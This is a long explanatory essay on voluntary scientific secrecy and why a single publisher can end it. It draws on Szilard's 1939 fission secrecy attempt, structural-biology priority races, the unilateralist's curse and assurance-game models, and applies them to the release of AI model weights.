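# Voluntary scientific secrecy and the single defector: nuclear fission, H5N1 bird flu and AI model weights

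## What collective withholding is, and the ways it ends

In the spring of 1939, a few physicists in the United States tried to stop their colleagues from publishing new results on nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee working at Columbia University, feared that the results would help Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. Leading physicists in America and Britain agreed to hold back their papers, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the fission work in Paris, refused, and the Columbia physicists then published too. Joliot-Curie's refusal largely ended the effort at self-censorship, according to *Leo Szilard*, a short official biography from the US Department of Energy.

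Independent parties have faced the same question several times since, most recently with AI models, of whether they can keep something dangerous unpublished when any one of them can release it.

Collective withholding occurs when several independent parties each choose not to release a result or an artefact, without being legally required to withhold it. This excludes government classification and the silence of a laboratory that is the only one to have the result or artefact. The parties may have an explicit agreement or may just make the same choice at the same time. Withholding can be worthwhile even if it is temporary. Szilard's circle asked for a delay until it was certain that no harm would follow. The value of withholding depends largely on how long the delay can last. The useful measure is lead time, the interval between the first group having a capability and the public having an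 equivalent.

### Facts, methods and artefacts

The parties may withhold a fact, a method or a working artefact, and these differ in how much work remains for anyone who obtains them.

The fact at issue in March 1939 was short enough to state in a sentence: a uranium nucleus gives off neutrons when it splits. Since neutrons also cause the splitting, the process might sustain itself in a chain reaction. Someone who learns this knows what to investigate but is still far from building a bomb. *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart's 1976 reconstruction of the episode, gives a partial list of nine discoveries that led to the weapon. Five were published at the time and four were not. There were therefore several secrets to keep, and revealing one did not mean revealing the rest.

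A method, meaning how to do the thing, takes longer to convey and requires more of the recipient. To detect the fission neutrons, an experimenter had to distinguish a few new neutrons from the many already fired at the uranium. Weart thinks only a few places had the ingenuity, the strong radioactive source and the interest to try.

A competent group that has the facts can often work out much of the method for itself. According to *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Physics Today, 2012), former bomb-project scientists argued after the war that there was "no secret to be kept". In the autumn of 1945, William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish it. They started from the official report and extrapolated into territory that the article calls dangerous.

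An artefact, such as an AI model's weights, leaves the least to do because it already works. The model behind a chatbot consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with a user's input to compute a reply. A training process adjusts the weights repeatedly until the replies improve, and this is the expensive part. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the finished weights are just files, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without knowing how the developer made it.

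Most companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model through an app or a programming interface. The company can then watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or fix a fault for everybody at once. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, though it is usually not fully "open source" because the developer tends to keep back the training code and data. Once the weights are on other people's machines, the company loses these controls. Safeguards, such as training the model to refuse to help with a cyberattack, are also much easier to remove, because users can retrain the model on examples they choose.

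The developer also cannot take the release back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with two open-weight models, acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain them for harm and that the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access. The public download page for *GLM-5.3*, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, offers a few lines of code that fetch the weights and start the model. Another company, Unsloth, hosts its own converted copy, *GLM-5.3-GGUF*. If Zhipu deleted its page, that copy would remain, and so would any saved on people's own disks. Bengio and colleagues do think that removing a model from the big hosting sites is a real barrier to casual users. Hardware is another barrier, at least for now. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German trade report, gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum and calls the hurdle brutal. Neither barrier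 will stop a well-equipped group that wants the model, which is presumably why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after release.

### Five endings

Collective withholding can end in any of these ways:

1. A defector, meaning a party that agreed to withhold, releases after all. The 1939 episode has no clear example. The group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington could have become one, having promised to hold back future papers, but Weart reports no breach.
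2. A holdout, meaning a party that is able to release and never agreed not to, goes ahead. Joliot-Curie had promised nothing. Likewise, the American company Anthropic's decision in 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks, placed no obligation on Zhipu AI, whose openly released GLM-5.3 has similar abilities according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.
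3. Someone who holds a copy but has no authority to publish it does so, which is a leak. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta had given only to approved researchers, on a public forum.
4. A second group reaches the same result without access to the first group's work. This is independent discovery, and the teams in Paris and at Columbia that each detected fission neutrons in early 1939 are an example.
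5. The parties decide together to publish. The H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012 reached print in this way, after a US advisory board dropped its objection.

The popular phrase "broken by a single defector" groups together defectors, holdouts, leaks and independent discovery. The differences matter because the same remedy doesn't work for all of them. A promise backed by a penalty might restrain a would-be defector, but it does nothing about a holdout, whom somebody first has to find and then persuade.

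The risk of a leak depends on security and on how many people have copies. *BloombergGPT* (2023), a paper by Bloomberg's researchers on a language model for finance, notes that giving access only to selected researchers does not guarantee against a leak. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that after a leak of weights, as after an open release, the developer cannot shut down the systems that others build. Theft may be the larger worry for the most valuable models. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

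Independent discovery is the hardest of these to prevent, since an agreement among those who hold a result doesn't bind a group that has yet to find it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how often it happens in structural biology, the field that works out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers there must deposit each finished structure in a shared database, which keeps it hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races in which two or more teams deposited the same structure before any of them could see a rival's. These involved about 5 per cent of the 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017. If the leading team in such a race had kept silent, it would typically have delayed the result by a few months. The figure leaves out cases where the second team was a year or two behind,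 so it understates how often someone else would eventually have found the same structure. The nearest equivalent in AI is the lag between closed and open-weight models, which Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 at less than a year on prominent tests of ability.

Real cases tend to combine these endings. In 1939 nobody broke a promise, but Joliot-Curie made an independent discovery that he could publish, and his refusal to withhold it led the Columbia physicists to decide to publish too.

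### Priority, and research that goes on

Much of the pressure against withholding comes from priority, the recognition scientists get for being first to publish a result. Scientists cannot own a fact of nature and can rarely sell one. Their profession rewards them with credit instead, and gives it for publishing because other people can check and build on a result only once it is published. The physicists of 1939 cared about priority as much as anyone. *Bringing the news of fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985) describes how Niels Bohr worked that January to protect the priority of Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, who had explained what fission was. Szilard's circle also planned to protect priority by having physicists send their papers to the journals as usual, which would certify who had found what and when, and delaying only the printing.

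Scientists overestimate how much they lose by coming second, if structural biology is a guide. Hill and Stein found that the losing paper in a race received 21 per cent fewer citations, the references in later papers that serve as a rough measure of credit. That left it with 44 per cent of the two papers' combined total. The 822 researchers they surveyed in the field expected the loser to receive 59 per cent fewer. They also put the chance of a rival overtaking them between submission and publication at 27 per cent, when the data showed about 3 per cent. Scientists asked to withhold a result will weigh the loss they expect, so a withholding scheme may have to offer more reassurance than the true risk calls for. These races were near-ties, however. A team that stayed silent for several years while others published would probably lose much more than 21 per cent, but the study did not measure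 that loss.

Credit for withheld work can also come late. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, expresses the hope that journals would publish the papers American physicists had voluntarily withheld from 1940 onwards, so that the physicists would be credited.

Withholding a paper keeps it out of print, whereas a moratorium is an agreed halt to the research itself. Under Szilard's 1939 proposal, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would have kept working and sent one another manuscripts privately. This asks much less of scientists than stopping work, but every month there is more to hide and more people are hiding it. The French group doubted that private copies in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. An AI company that withholds weights is in a comparable position. It continues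 to train new models and often sells access to the model whose weights it withholds.

Some arrangements fall between silence and full release. In prepublication review, authors submit a paper to a committee that may advise delay, cuts or no publication. Staged release means releasing in steps, with time between them to watch for harm or prepare defences. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* recommends that any developer planning to open its weights offer hosted access first, and release the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient period. Staged release works to the extent that nobody else releases an equivalent in the meantime.

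### Why the known cases may mislead

Attempts to keep a secret are by nature hard to observe, as Weart remarks at the start of the 1976 article. Weart needed the physicists' private papers and a set of interviews to reconstruct their attempt nearly four decades later, even though it had failed in public. A completely successful attempt might leave historians nothing to find, so the famous cases are a skewed sample.

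A toy calculation shows how skewed the record could be. Suppose a share s of all attempts at withholding succeed, and outsiders hear about every failure but hear about each success only with probability k. Successes then make up sk / (sk + 1 − s) of the known cases. If half of all attempts succeed and one in five of those becomes known, the record will show one success for every five failures. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real k.

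The record can also make withholding look more successful than it was. Some attempts fail so early that they too leave almost no trace. In 1935 Szilard proposed something like a conspiracy of the scientists in the field to colleagues in Britain, who showed little enthusiasm. If he had remained obscure, probably no one would know about the proposal. Other secrets hold only because nobody else was close to the result, so the silence achieved nothing and should not count as a success for the agreement.

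Structural biology avoids most of this because its database also records finished projects that were never published, so Hill and Stein could count the losers as well as the winners. No such public register exists for dangerous results. AI models fall between these two cases. A company that sells access to a model cannot easily hide that the model exists, so outsiders can see that it is withholding the weights and can time how long an open-weight equivalent takes to appear. They cannot do this for models that a laboratory trains but never announces.

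## Models of why one publisher is enough

The known cases are few and probably unrepresentative, so models are useful for estimating how often collective withholding is likely to fail. It can fail because someone makes an honest mistake, or because the parties distrust each other even when none of them makes a mistake. In both cases, the risk of failure rises quickly with the number of parties.

### The unilateralist's curse

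*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces its problem with an invented case. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing would help people who want to develop defences, but it would also help anyone who wants a terrible weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread widely. Each scientist wants what is best for everyone, but because any one of them can publish, the most optimistic scientist decides for the whole group.

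Their model has N parties, each able to release a result whose true value to the world is V. If V is negative, release does more harm than good. No party can see V. Each sees V plus a random error of its own, unrelated to anyone else's error, and releases if the total comes out positive. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is no bigger than x. A party then correctly holds back a harmful result with probability F(−V), and all N of them hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The chance that somebody releases it is therefore

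P(release) = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V = −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so that the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is about 0.84, so one party acting alone would wrongly release 16 per cent of the time. With five parties the chance is 58 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent, although each party is exactly as careful as before. The chances for milder and more serious harms are:

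| Parties able to release | V = −0.5 | V = −1 | V = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 82% | 21% |

At V = −3, the chance that at least one of ten parties will release is only about 1 per cent. The curse is therefore mainly a problem for contested cases. If a release would obviously be a disaster, someone is likely to misjudge it only when the number of parties is enormous. A release that competent people can reasonably disagree about will probably happen, and much of the argument over AI weights concerns releases of this kind.

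Each party in the model is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The bias toward release comes entirely from the rule that one release is enough. If the result is good (V = +1), it stays unpublished only when all five parties are pessimistic enough to withhold it, which happens about once in 10,000 times. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

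Of the paper's historical examples, the introduction of rabbits to Australia fits the model more clearly than the publication of how a hydrogen bomb works. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, as many others could have done, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, when perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked and all had kept it secret, staff at the Progressive magazine worked out the mechanism and printed it. They believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong, and if they weren't, the episode is not an instance of the curse.

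The model also covers only a single decision, whereas withholding has to last. If five parties each reconsidered every year, with an independent error each time, the risk that one of them would publish within two years would be 82 per cent, the same as for a single decision by ten parties. People mostly repeat their earlier view, so the true figure would be lower. But new managers and owners bring new judgements, and one party changing its mind once is enough for publication.

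### The principle of conformity

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, just enough that the group as a whole no longer acts too often.

The obvious way to comply is for the parties to share their evidence and reasoning in the hope of agreeing. But people often still disagree after a full discussion, and when a result is dangerous, the parties may disagree about whether to share it at all.

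A party that cannot talk to the others can still require a higher estimate of a release's value before going ahead. It should ask what the release is probably worth given that everyone else looked at it and decided against. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for a simple case, in which true values vary around zero as widely as the errors in the estimates. The threshold is 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four. Four parties who used it would release a harmful result (V = −1) about 9 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, and still release a good one (V = +1) 94 per cent of the time.

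The parties can also keep their own opinions but hand over the decision, or, in the paper's phrase, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a silly rule would work, such as letting the tallest person decide, because then only one person's error counts. More practically, the parties could defer to existing laws and customs. A group of scientific journals created one such custom in the early 2000s when they agreed to screen papers for easily misused information. The parties could also hold a majority vote. If they have no contact, each could guess how a vote would go and abide by the guess.

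For five parties with the same errors as before, the rules compare as follows:

| Who decides | Harmful result released (V = −1) | Good result released (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one party | 58% | 99.99% |
| One party chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

A vote looks very good here, but only if all five parties accept the outcome. If four do and the fifth releases whenever it thinks that best, the chance of a harmful release rises from 3 per cent to 17 per cent, slightly higher than if one party decided alone. The 17 per cent figure assumes that the fifth party has ordinary judgement, but a party that refuses to accept the vote probably does so because it is keener to release than the rest. If its estimates run one unit too high, it will release the harmful result half the time,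 whatever the others do.

Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations able to alter the climate, one of which wants to vote on whether to do so but will go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for denying that nation a vote. Excluding it seems fair but would not stop it. They also note that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who thought the project a bad idea and so never developed the ability. An AI company that declined to train a dangerous model, for example, would have no say in whether others released theirs. National law has a similar limit, because it shifts the problem from individual parties to countries, and the most permissive country then determines the outcome.

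The last row of the table shows the opposite fault. If every party has a veto, the most pessimistic judgement decides, and the world loses 58 per cent of the good releases. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and mention the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, any one of which can block a resolution. Davis (2020) argues in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* that individuals who can suppress something on a group's behalf are as prone to error as individuals who can release it. Anyone designing a prepublication review should take this seriously, though the two errors do not do equal harm, because a committee that wrongly blocks a paper can approve it a year later, while nobody can recall model weights once they are released.

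### Shared errors and parties that think ahead

The figures so far assume that each party errs independently, but real scientists and companies do not, because they read the same papers and hire from the same places. If half of the variation in each party's error came from a shared source, the chance that at least one of five parties releases a harmful result would fall from 58 to 41 per cent, and for ten parties from 82 to 54 per cent. If errors were completely shared, the chance would be 16 per cent for any number of parties, the same as for one.

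Nobody has a large set of real judgements about publication with known right answers, so it is hard to say how strongly such judgements are correlated. The nearest measurement comes from language models. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models accept or reject items such as factual claims and pieces of computer code, and collected 174,384 votes. Among openly available models from different families, the underlying errors had an average correlation of about 0.6, so even models from independent developers tended to be wrong on the same items.

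Shared errors weaken the curse, but also its remedies. Li and Hai show that correlation reduces how well a unanimity requirement protects against bad proposals, and that a majority vote can err even with infinitely many voters. If every member of an industry is too optimistic about release, a vote won't correct the error, and a harmful release can happen without an outlier.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, objects that the parties in the basic model do not reason carefully enough. A party's choice matters only if nobody else publishes, so a sensible party will reason as if the others have all stayed silent. Their silence is evidence that publication is a bad idea, so it should stay silent too. But if every party reasons this way, they will all stay silent whatever they privately believe. Their silence is then no longer evidence, and each might as well go back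 to trusting its own judgement. Parties that favour publication can escape this circle by publishing only some of the time.

The essay gives an example with 15 parties, each 75 per cent likely to judge correctly whether a paper is good or harmful, and each equally averse to publishing a harmful paper and suppressing a good one. In equilibrium, where no party gains by changing its behaviour, each party that judges the paper good should publish it with a probability of about 15 per cent. A harmful paper then comes out 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if every party simply followed its own judgement. As more parties join, the figure levels off at about 42 per cent, so careful reasoning removes the part of the curse that grows with numbers. The risk of error is still large, and the 15 parties would also suppress a good paper 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote of the same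 15 would make either mistake less than 2 per cent of the time.

Some evidence suggests that people can reason this way. In a study the essay cites, firms bidding in US federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. But bidders know roughly how many rivals they have and why those rivals stopped bidding. A laboratory with a dangerous result often does not know who else has it, and a rival's silence may have nothing to do with danger. Many AI companies, for example, withhold weights because they make money by selling access. Their decision to withhold is poor evidence that they think release would be harmful, so other companies have little reason to be influenced by it.

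### Whether the curse does more harm than good

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't obviously support them, since dissenters and visionaries began much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of nearly everybody around them. They give as a hard case Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War. The officials with access to the documents, if asked, would probably have voted against him. In an earlier working version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas went further. They admitted that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church, and called this implication embarrassing.

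They reply that successful rebels may simply be easier to remember. Or past societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped by offsetting the deference, in which case removing the curse would have made things worse. The 2013 version adds that all those separate acts of defiance may have amounted to one large bet on science that happened to succeed. If the good record was luck, it gives no reason to expect the next unilateral act to go well. If excessive deference is still common, the principle of conformity could do damage today. They suspect that modern science, which gives its prizes for originality, has much less of that deference than Galileo's time did.

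An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes the historical record more at face value. It lists examples such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that fear of punishment and group loyalty still prevent far more good acts than bad ones. A general principle of conformity would add to this effect. The essay makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it says people already understand the harms and well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor. That exception covers much of the subject here, but it offers less reassurance about AI weights, because people disagree about the harms and the well-meaning individual may be a company with the means to act on its opinion.

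One publisher is also enough to spread a beneficial discovery. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the flipside of the curse: if a single state worked out how to keep advanced AI aligned with human intentions and shared the method, others would probably adopt it. A norm against acting alone would need to allow such sharing.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016), another Oxford researcher, accepts the mathematics but doubts how often it matters, because institutions already deal with many such situations. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because the later stages of drug testing exist to catch the problem. No single city is likely to start altering the climate over the world's objections. Armstrong thinks the curse is serious for rare catastrophes, badly regulated fields and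 new technologies, where society has not yet built the later stages that would catch a mistake. He names future AI as an example of all three. Asking whether those later stages exist seems the most useful test of the lot, because it directs attention to what happens after a release. For open weights, there is no later stage at which anybody could stop the product.

### Distrust without any mistake

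The unilateralist's curse arises only when somebody misjudges the value of a release. Withholding can also fail when all the parties know it is best for everyone, because they do not trust one another to withhold.

Let each party receive S if everyone withholds, R if it publishes, and L if it withholds while another party publishes. Assume S > R > L. Everyone's favourite outcome is for all to keep quiet, and the worst is to keep quiet for nothing. If a party thinks there is a probability q that all the others will hold, withholding is worth qS + (1 − q)L to it on average, and publishing is worth R. It should withhold only if

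q ≥ (R − L) / (S − L)

Suppose, for illustration, that S = 10, R = 6 and L = 0. The party then needs to be at least 60 per cent sure that all the others will hold. If there are five others, acting independently, each has to be about 90 per cent reliable, since 0.9 to the fifth power is about 0.6. If there are ten, each has to be about 95 per cent reliable. A party that trusts each of its rivals can therefore still be right to publish first.

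Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. No party wants to publish if the others will stay silent, whereas in the better-known prisoner's dilemma each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. An assurance game has two stable outcomes: all withhold or all publish, in each case because they expect the others to do the same. A rumour could move the parties from withholding to publishing. The doubts in Paris in 1939 about whether four countries could keep a secret were partly of this kind.

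The condition is harder to meet the longer the silence has to last. If each of the five other parties has a 91 per cent chance of staying silent in any one year, the chance that all five stay silent for a year is 62 per cent, just enough to justify joining. The chance that they all stay silent for two years is 39 per cent. If the payoffs stay the same, a party that is right to agree to one year of silence should therefore refuse two.

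Mistakes and distrust also reinforce each other. In the earlier example, each party had a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking a harmful release was good, so each was only 84 per cent reliable. The chance that five such parties all withhold it is 42 per cent, well below the 60 per cent required. A party could therefore trust its rivals' motives completely and still publish because it doubts their judgement.

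The formula suggests two ways to make secrecy easier to sustain. One is to penalise publishing, which lowers R. If R fell from 6 to 4 in the illustration, each of the five others would need to be only 83 per cent reliable. The other is to protect those who keep quiet, which raises L and also reduces the reliability required. Szilard tried to do this by proposing that journals record the date of each withheld paper. How much his plan could achieve depends on how much a scientist loses by coming second.

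### The cost of coming second

The structural biology races that Hill and Stein studied give some idea of this loss. In one, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and at Leiden deposited the same protein complex in the shared database a week apart in spring 2013. Irvine was first, and its paper appeared in *Science*. Leiden's paper appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39 citations in five years, compared with 52 for Irvine's.

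The winner was hard to predict. Famous laboratories lost to obscure ones and the reverse, so it is reasonable to attribute most of the difference in outcomes to the order of finishing. The losing paper received 21 per cent fewer citations overall and was nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in one of the ten top journals. Most of the citation gap was due to the journal in which each paper appeared, and among papers in the same journal it was only 4 per cent. About 85 per cent of the losing projects were still published, compared with the 67 per cent that surveyed scientists expected.

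To illustrate how much exaggerated fears might matter, we can keep the invented payoffs S = 10 and R = 6 and assume that scientists care only about citations. If coming second reduces the reward by 21 per cent, L is about 4.7, and a party needs to be only 24 per cent sure that all the others will hold. If it believes the reduction is 59 per cent, as the surveyed scientists did on average, it needs to be 47 per cent sure. Telling people that the true figure is 21 per cent would therefore halve the trust they need in the others.

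That would work only for a short silence, though, because the races were near-ties. Hill and Stein found that top journals rarely, if ever, accepted a paper submitted after a rival had published. Teams who lost at an earlier stage took 1.4 years longer to finish than those who lost after depositing, partly because they widened the project to save something from it. A long secret would bring L much closer to zero, its value in the first illustration.

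Losing a race also hurts some scientists more than others. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one took 65 per cent of the two papers' citations, compared with 46 per cent when the little-known one won. Scientists who had lost a race received 20 per cent fewer citations for their later work, with a drop of 34 per cent for novices and 16 per cent for veterans. Famous scientists therefore risk less by waiting, and they tend to be the ones who propose that everyone wait. The people they most need to persuade may be young researchers at little-known institutions.

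Early crystallographers in structural biology, who worked out structures by passing X-rays through crystals, had an honour system that discouraged anyone from taking on a project that another group had under way. According to the history that Hill and Stein draw on, it broke down as the field became larger and more competitive. The system covered the choice of projects, not secrecy, but it failed in the way the second model would predict.

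An AI company's R and L are measured in customers, staff and investment rather than citations. A company that sells access to its model already collects much of the reward while withholding the weights. A new rival with few customers may have nothing comparable to lose, and it can gain attention by giving its weights away. Its R may therefore be larger than S, in which case it would publish even if it trusted every other company not to.

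### How soon somebody else gets there

Both models assume a fixed number of parties, but that number grows whenever another group makes the same discovery. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and in 1961 Robert Merton assembled 264. The lists include calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each invented. They show that independent discovery happens but not how often, since nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made.

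Later studies started from whole populations of research. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews them and puts the rate at about 2 to 3 per cent for ordinary papers. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63 per cent said that another group had beaten them to a result at some point in their career, but only 1.2 per cent said it had happened to their current project. If those projects were on average halfway through, that suggests a rate of about 2.5 per cent per project. A study of evolutionary medicine found that 5.6 per cent of important technical words new to the field were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. That figure is probably too high, because it includes cases where the same author used the word in two papers. The rate was far lower for US patents, with 1,329 formal disputes over who invented something first for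 some 6.3 million patents.

Important results are probably harder to withhold collectively than average rates of rediscovery suggest. If the chance of rediscovery stays between 2 and 3 per cent a year, the odds are better than even that nobody else will find a withheld result within twenty years. But those rates are averages over mostly unimportant work, and scientists crowd towards problems that look important. The most popular group of proteins in the structural biologists' database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. New Things Under the Sun suggests 10 per cent a year as a possible rate for important papers, which would leave only a 12 per cent chance of twenty years without a rediscovery. A secret would have an even chance of lasting 27 years at 2.5 per cent a year, and about six and a half years at 10 per cent.

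People can nearly always see in advance the importance of results that somebody thinks worth withholding, so the higher rate is the better guide. Even so, a whole community can miss something for a long time. After the Cold War, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years. Diaconis had asked everyone in the United States who might know, while Soviet mathematicians had already worked extensively on such problems. Secrecy is most likely to work when outsiders don't know there is anything to look for.

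AI models don't have this protection, because the companies advertise what their models can do. Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by less than a year, which implies a rate of catching up many times higher than 10 per cent.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a rate of this kind in a model of AI release. Someone without access to a withheld AI model may still get an equivalent through independent development, theft, a leak or a rival's release. If each route has a constant rate and the routes are independent, the rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by the total. For example, if five rivals would each release an equivalent at a rate of 0.1 a year and theft adds another 0.1, the total is 0.6 a year and the average wait is 20 months. Closing off any one of these six routes would lengthen the wait only slightly, to 24 months.

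The rates also differ from person to person, and Commey's main concern is that withholding may delay the wrong people. In the baseline case, Commey assumes that well-resourced attackers take about 13 months on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders about 17. After a year, 39 per cent of the attackers would still lack an equivalent, compared with 50 per cent of the defenders, so an open release would help the defenders slightly more. But each of the four policies Commey simulated, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, came out best under some assumptions, so this doesn't show that release is the better policy. The best policy depends heavily on opportunists, who have neither the money to develop a substitute nor the skill to steal one. Withholding keeps the model from nearly all of them until somebody else publishes.

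## The attempt to keep fission results secret in spring 1939

The 1939 attempt is better documented than most secrets. Many of the letters and cables between New York and Paris survive, and several of the people involved later explained their thinking. Most of those explanations date from the 1960s, when everyone knew the outcome, and they sometimes contradict the letters, which are more reliable.

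### Why the number of neutrons mattered

Splitting one uranium nucleus releases far too little energy to be useful, so a power station or a bomb needs a chain reaction. In January 1939 nobody knew whether one was possible, because nobody had checked whether fission releases neutrons.

Even if it does, many of them go to waste. Some escape through the surface of the uranium, as Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, explain, while impurities or the uranium itself absorb others without any splitting. Suppose each fission releases ν neutrons (the Greek letter nu), and a share p of them go on to split another nucleus. Each fission then leads on average to k others, where

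k = ν × p

The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. At k = 0.9, a thousand fissions lead to 900 more, then 810, and after fifty rounds only about five. At k = 2, a single fission leads to more than a million in the twentieth round, and after about eighty rounds the total roughly equals the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium.

The value of ν therefore sets how much waste a chain reaction can tolerate:

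| Neutrons per fission (ν) | Source of the figure | Share that must cause another fission |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Columbia's estimate, March 1939 | 50% |
| 2.5 | Approximate true value | 40% |
| 3.5 | Paris estimate, April 1939 | 29% |

The Columbia physicists thought a chain reaction would be barely possible if each fission released two neutrons, but much easier if it released three and a half. Counting the neutrons was even harder than showing that fission released any. In March the French reported that fission released neutrons, and in April they published the number. The April paper had a much larger effect.

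### Earlier attempts at secrecy

Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. He recalls in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) that the idea came to him as he crossed a London street, after reading that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed talk of atomic power as moonshine. He had also read *The World Set Free*, an H. G. Wells novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he had some sense of where a chain reaction might lead.

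In 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction. Patents normally make ideas public, and in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked the historian of nuclear secrecy about this apparent contradiction. Szilard said that British law allowed a patent to be kept secret if the inventor assigned it to the government, so he assigned his to the Admiralty. It stayed secret until 1949.

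Szilard's patent contained little worth hiding. Wellerstein concludes on his blog, Restricted Data, that it described neither a bomb nor a working reactor. Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and much of his scheme relied on hypothetical particles made of several neutrons bound together. Wellerstein thinks Szilard's contemporaries could reasonably ignore the patent.

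The patent also did Szilard some harm. Weart reports that British physicists were unenthusiastic about his 1935 proposal for secrecy partly because they suspected him of patenting his ideas to make money, and partly because they found scientific secrecy alien.

People have cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and successfully reduced the risk. MIRI, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, announced in *New report* (2015) a 72-page case study by Katja Grace to check whether that story is true. Szilard's patent showed real but incomplete foresight. He already had most of the right questions when the discovery of fission supplied what was missing.

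Columbia had a very short-lived secrecy pact before Szilard's. On 25 January 1939 John Dunning's group there confirmed that uranium splits. Two days later Dunning wrote in a laboratory notebook that the group had agreed to keep the work "rigorously quiet" because of what atomic energy might mean internationally. But Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi had already described the European discovery of fission at a Washington conference on 26 January, and on 28 January the news was on the front page of a Washington newspaper. Badash and colleagues think the pact never had a chance, because several laboratories were bound to reach the same result even if one group kept quiet. Within days the Carnegie Institution, Johns Hopkins, Berkeley and Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris had all confirmed fission.

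### A letter that did not quite ask

Fission was public knowledge, but no one had yet published evidence that it released neutrons. Szilard wanted to find out whether it did, and to reach the few other laboratories likely to investigate. *America 1938 through November 1940*, a collection of his notes, describes the aim as keeping the secret among America, England and France, so that Germany would not develop the bomb first and use it in the coming war.

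Szilard began with Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, who had left Italy because its race laws affected his Jewish wife. Szilard asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to suggest to Fermi that they keep the matter quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant 10 per cent. Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. In Szilard's telling, both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

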